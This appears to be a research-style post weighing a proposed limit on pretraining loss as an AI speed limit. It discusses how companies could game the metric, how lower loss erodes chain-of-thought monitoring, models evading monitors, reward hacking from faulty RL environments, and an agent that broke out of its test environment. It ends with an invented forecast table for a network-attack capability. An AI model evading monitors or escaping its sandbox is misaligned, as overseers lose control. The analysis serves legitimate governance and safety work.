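Pachocki's main premise is that surprising new abilities come mostly from progress in predicting text. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, which makes it very hard to set a limit just below a particular danger. Pachocki concedes that the abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 are unknown and that developers may not be testing for them. But this uncertainty is also a reason to have a general limit. Developers can use loss to judge when to expect new abilities, even though they can't write tests for abilities nobody has thought of.

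Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the relevant scores. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 scored 137 on a broad capability measure and o3 scored 149. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 16 months of progress at the pace Epoch AI estimated for the best models, and a limit on loss alone would have detected none of it. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room to fix this, but the proposal doesn't specify the measurements or how they would be combined.

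Loss bears directly on monitoring, the subject of Pachocki's milestone. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning reveals less of what they are doing. This is a better argument for limiting loss than the link with general intelligence, because it identifies a specific safeguard that weakens as loss falls. draganover also notes that changes in a model's design can further increase this ability, so a developer should measure unwritten reasoning directly as well as loss.

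### Comparison and gaming

Developers can only share a limit on loss if they measure loss on the same scale. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76 per token over 1,000 tokens, for a total of 760. An equally good model that splits the same text into 1,200 tokens has a loss of 0.63 per token, and would already appear to be below the 0.68 to 0.70 window.

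OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives both models the same score. A shared test text is harder to arrange. Every company would have to keep it out of its training data, and OpenAI can hardly share its private code with competitors. An outside body could hold a secret text and run the measurement, but companies would have to give it access to their base models. Mowshowitz's suggestion of starting with trends inside each company would track progress without a shared text, but it can't produce one number that is common to all companies.

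Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening its models, and so easily avoid the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, agrees that perplexity is easy to game. Davidmanheim replies that it is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but admits that sabotaging the result on a particular text would be trivial. The objection is strong against a voluntary limit on one number that each company measures for itself. It is weaker if companies must also act whenever a capability test crosses its own limit, because a falsely high loss would not hide what the finished model can do. However, acting on any one of several triggers leads to more false alarms.

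### What developers would do instead

A company that can't lower its loss further may put more into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this more dangerous, because a model can learn unintended behaviour from flawed tasks. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and, 凤凰网 reports, has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. OpenAI is concerned that better pretraining makes monitoring harder, while Anthropic is concerned that more reinforcement learning creates more problems for monitors to catch. If both are right, limiting only one kind of training would shift the risk to the other. A limit on the finished model's capability would cover both, but would apply later in development.

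Better methods would also accumulate during a pause. Lorica lists this among the problems with a limit on pretraining, and Stein-Perlman adds that the stored-up progress could come out all at once if a rival stole it. Suppose a limit holds training compute steady for a year while methods become three times as efficient. The first model trained after the pause would have three times the effective compute for the same raw compute, which would raise a 5% success rate to 14% if s is 1, or 32% if s is 2. Developers should therefore test before resuming at full scale. Stein-Perlman would prefer to cap compute or, as a second choice, delay the release of new models. A compute cap would slow the experiments that produce better methods, but it would have to tighten over time to offset the methods researchers still find.

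Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone knows how to gather strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and none of the published replies answers this. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, but a developer would still have to show that the new monitor catches a model that is trying to avoid it. The limit is vague, and the conditions for crossing it will be too until someone specifies that test.

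### Kaplan's alternative and outside evaluators

Kaplan wants to keep loss as one measure and add three others: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last follows from Kaplan's stated aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors) without human oversight. Each added measure covers something that loss doesn't measure, but each also has weaknesses. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on the speed-up.

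Someone other than the developer therefore has to see the data. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so that they can verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures of AI progress. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes five elements that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a minimum for legislation, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Competition makes voluntary limits fragile. When an agent broke out of its test environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models, and Constantin reports that the company considers the harm to its competitive position real. Evaluators who can see the data can detect a broken promise, but they can't stop a training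 run unless a contract or a law gives them the power.

### What to record for one capability

A general limit doesn't specify what to do about a particular danger. To decide that, a planner should choose one capability and record enough about each test for someone else to calculate the next one. The entries below are invented examples for an agent that attacks a well-defended power company.

| Item | Entry |
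|---|---|
| Task | Take control of a specified network while human defenders respond |
| Model | 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of it reinforcement learning; loss of 0.74 on the company's own test text |
| Test conditions | 50 million tokens per attempt, safeguards off, current hacking tools |
| Result | 3 successes in 200 attempts (1.5%, 95% interval 0.3% to 4.3%) |
| Slope s | Between 1 and 2, from earlier models and related tasks |
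| Action level | 20%, with safeguards already built and tested |
| Forecast at twice the effective compute | 0.6% to 15% |
| Forecast at four times | 1% to 42% |

The low forecast uses the low end of the measured rate and a slope of 1, and the high forecast uses the high end and a slope of 2. The agent could be well past the action level by the time of a fourfold increase, so the planner should test again at a twofold increase, which is about three months away at the usual rate of growth. If the safeguards still needed three months of work, that work would have to start now, because three months after that test the success rate could reach the fourfold forecast.

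The record should also list events that bring the test forward, such as a large new reinforcement learning run, a cheaper way to use more tokens, a new tool, or a loss well below the forecast. It should name who can delay the next model if the result is bad, and that person should not be running the training. The planner should write the forecast before the next model is trained and leave it unchanged. After a few models, the record will show whether loss or effective compute predicted this capability in advance. Yudkowsky found this kind of evidence missing from OpenAI's chart.
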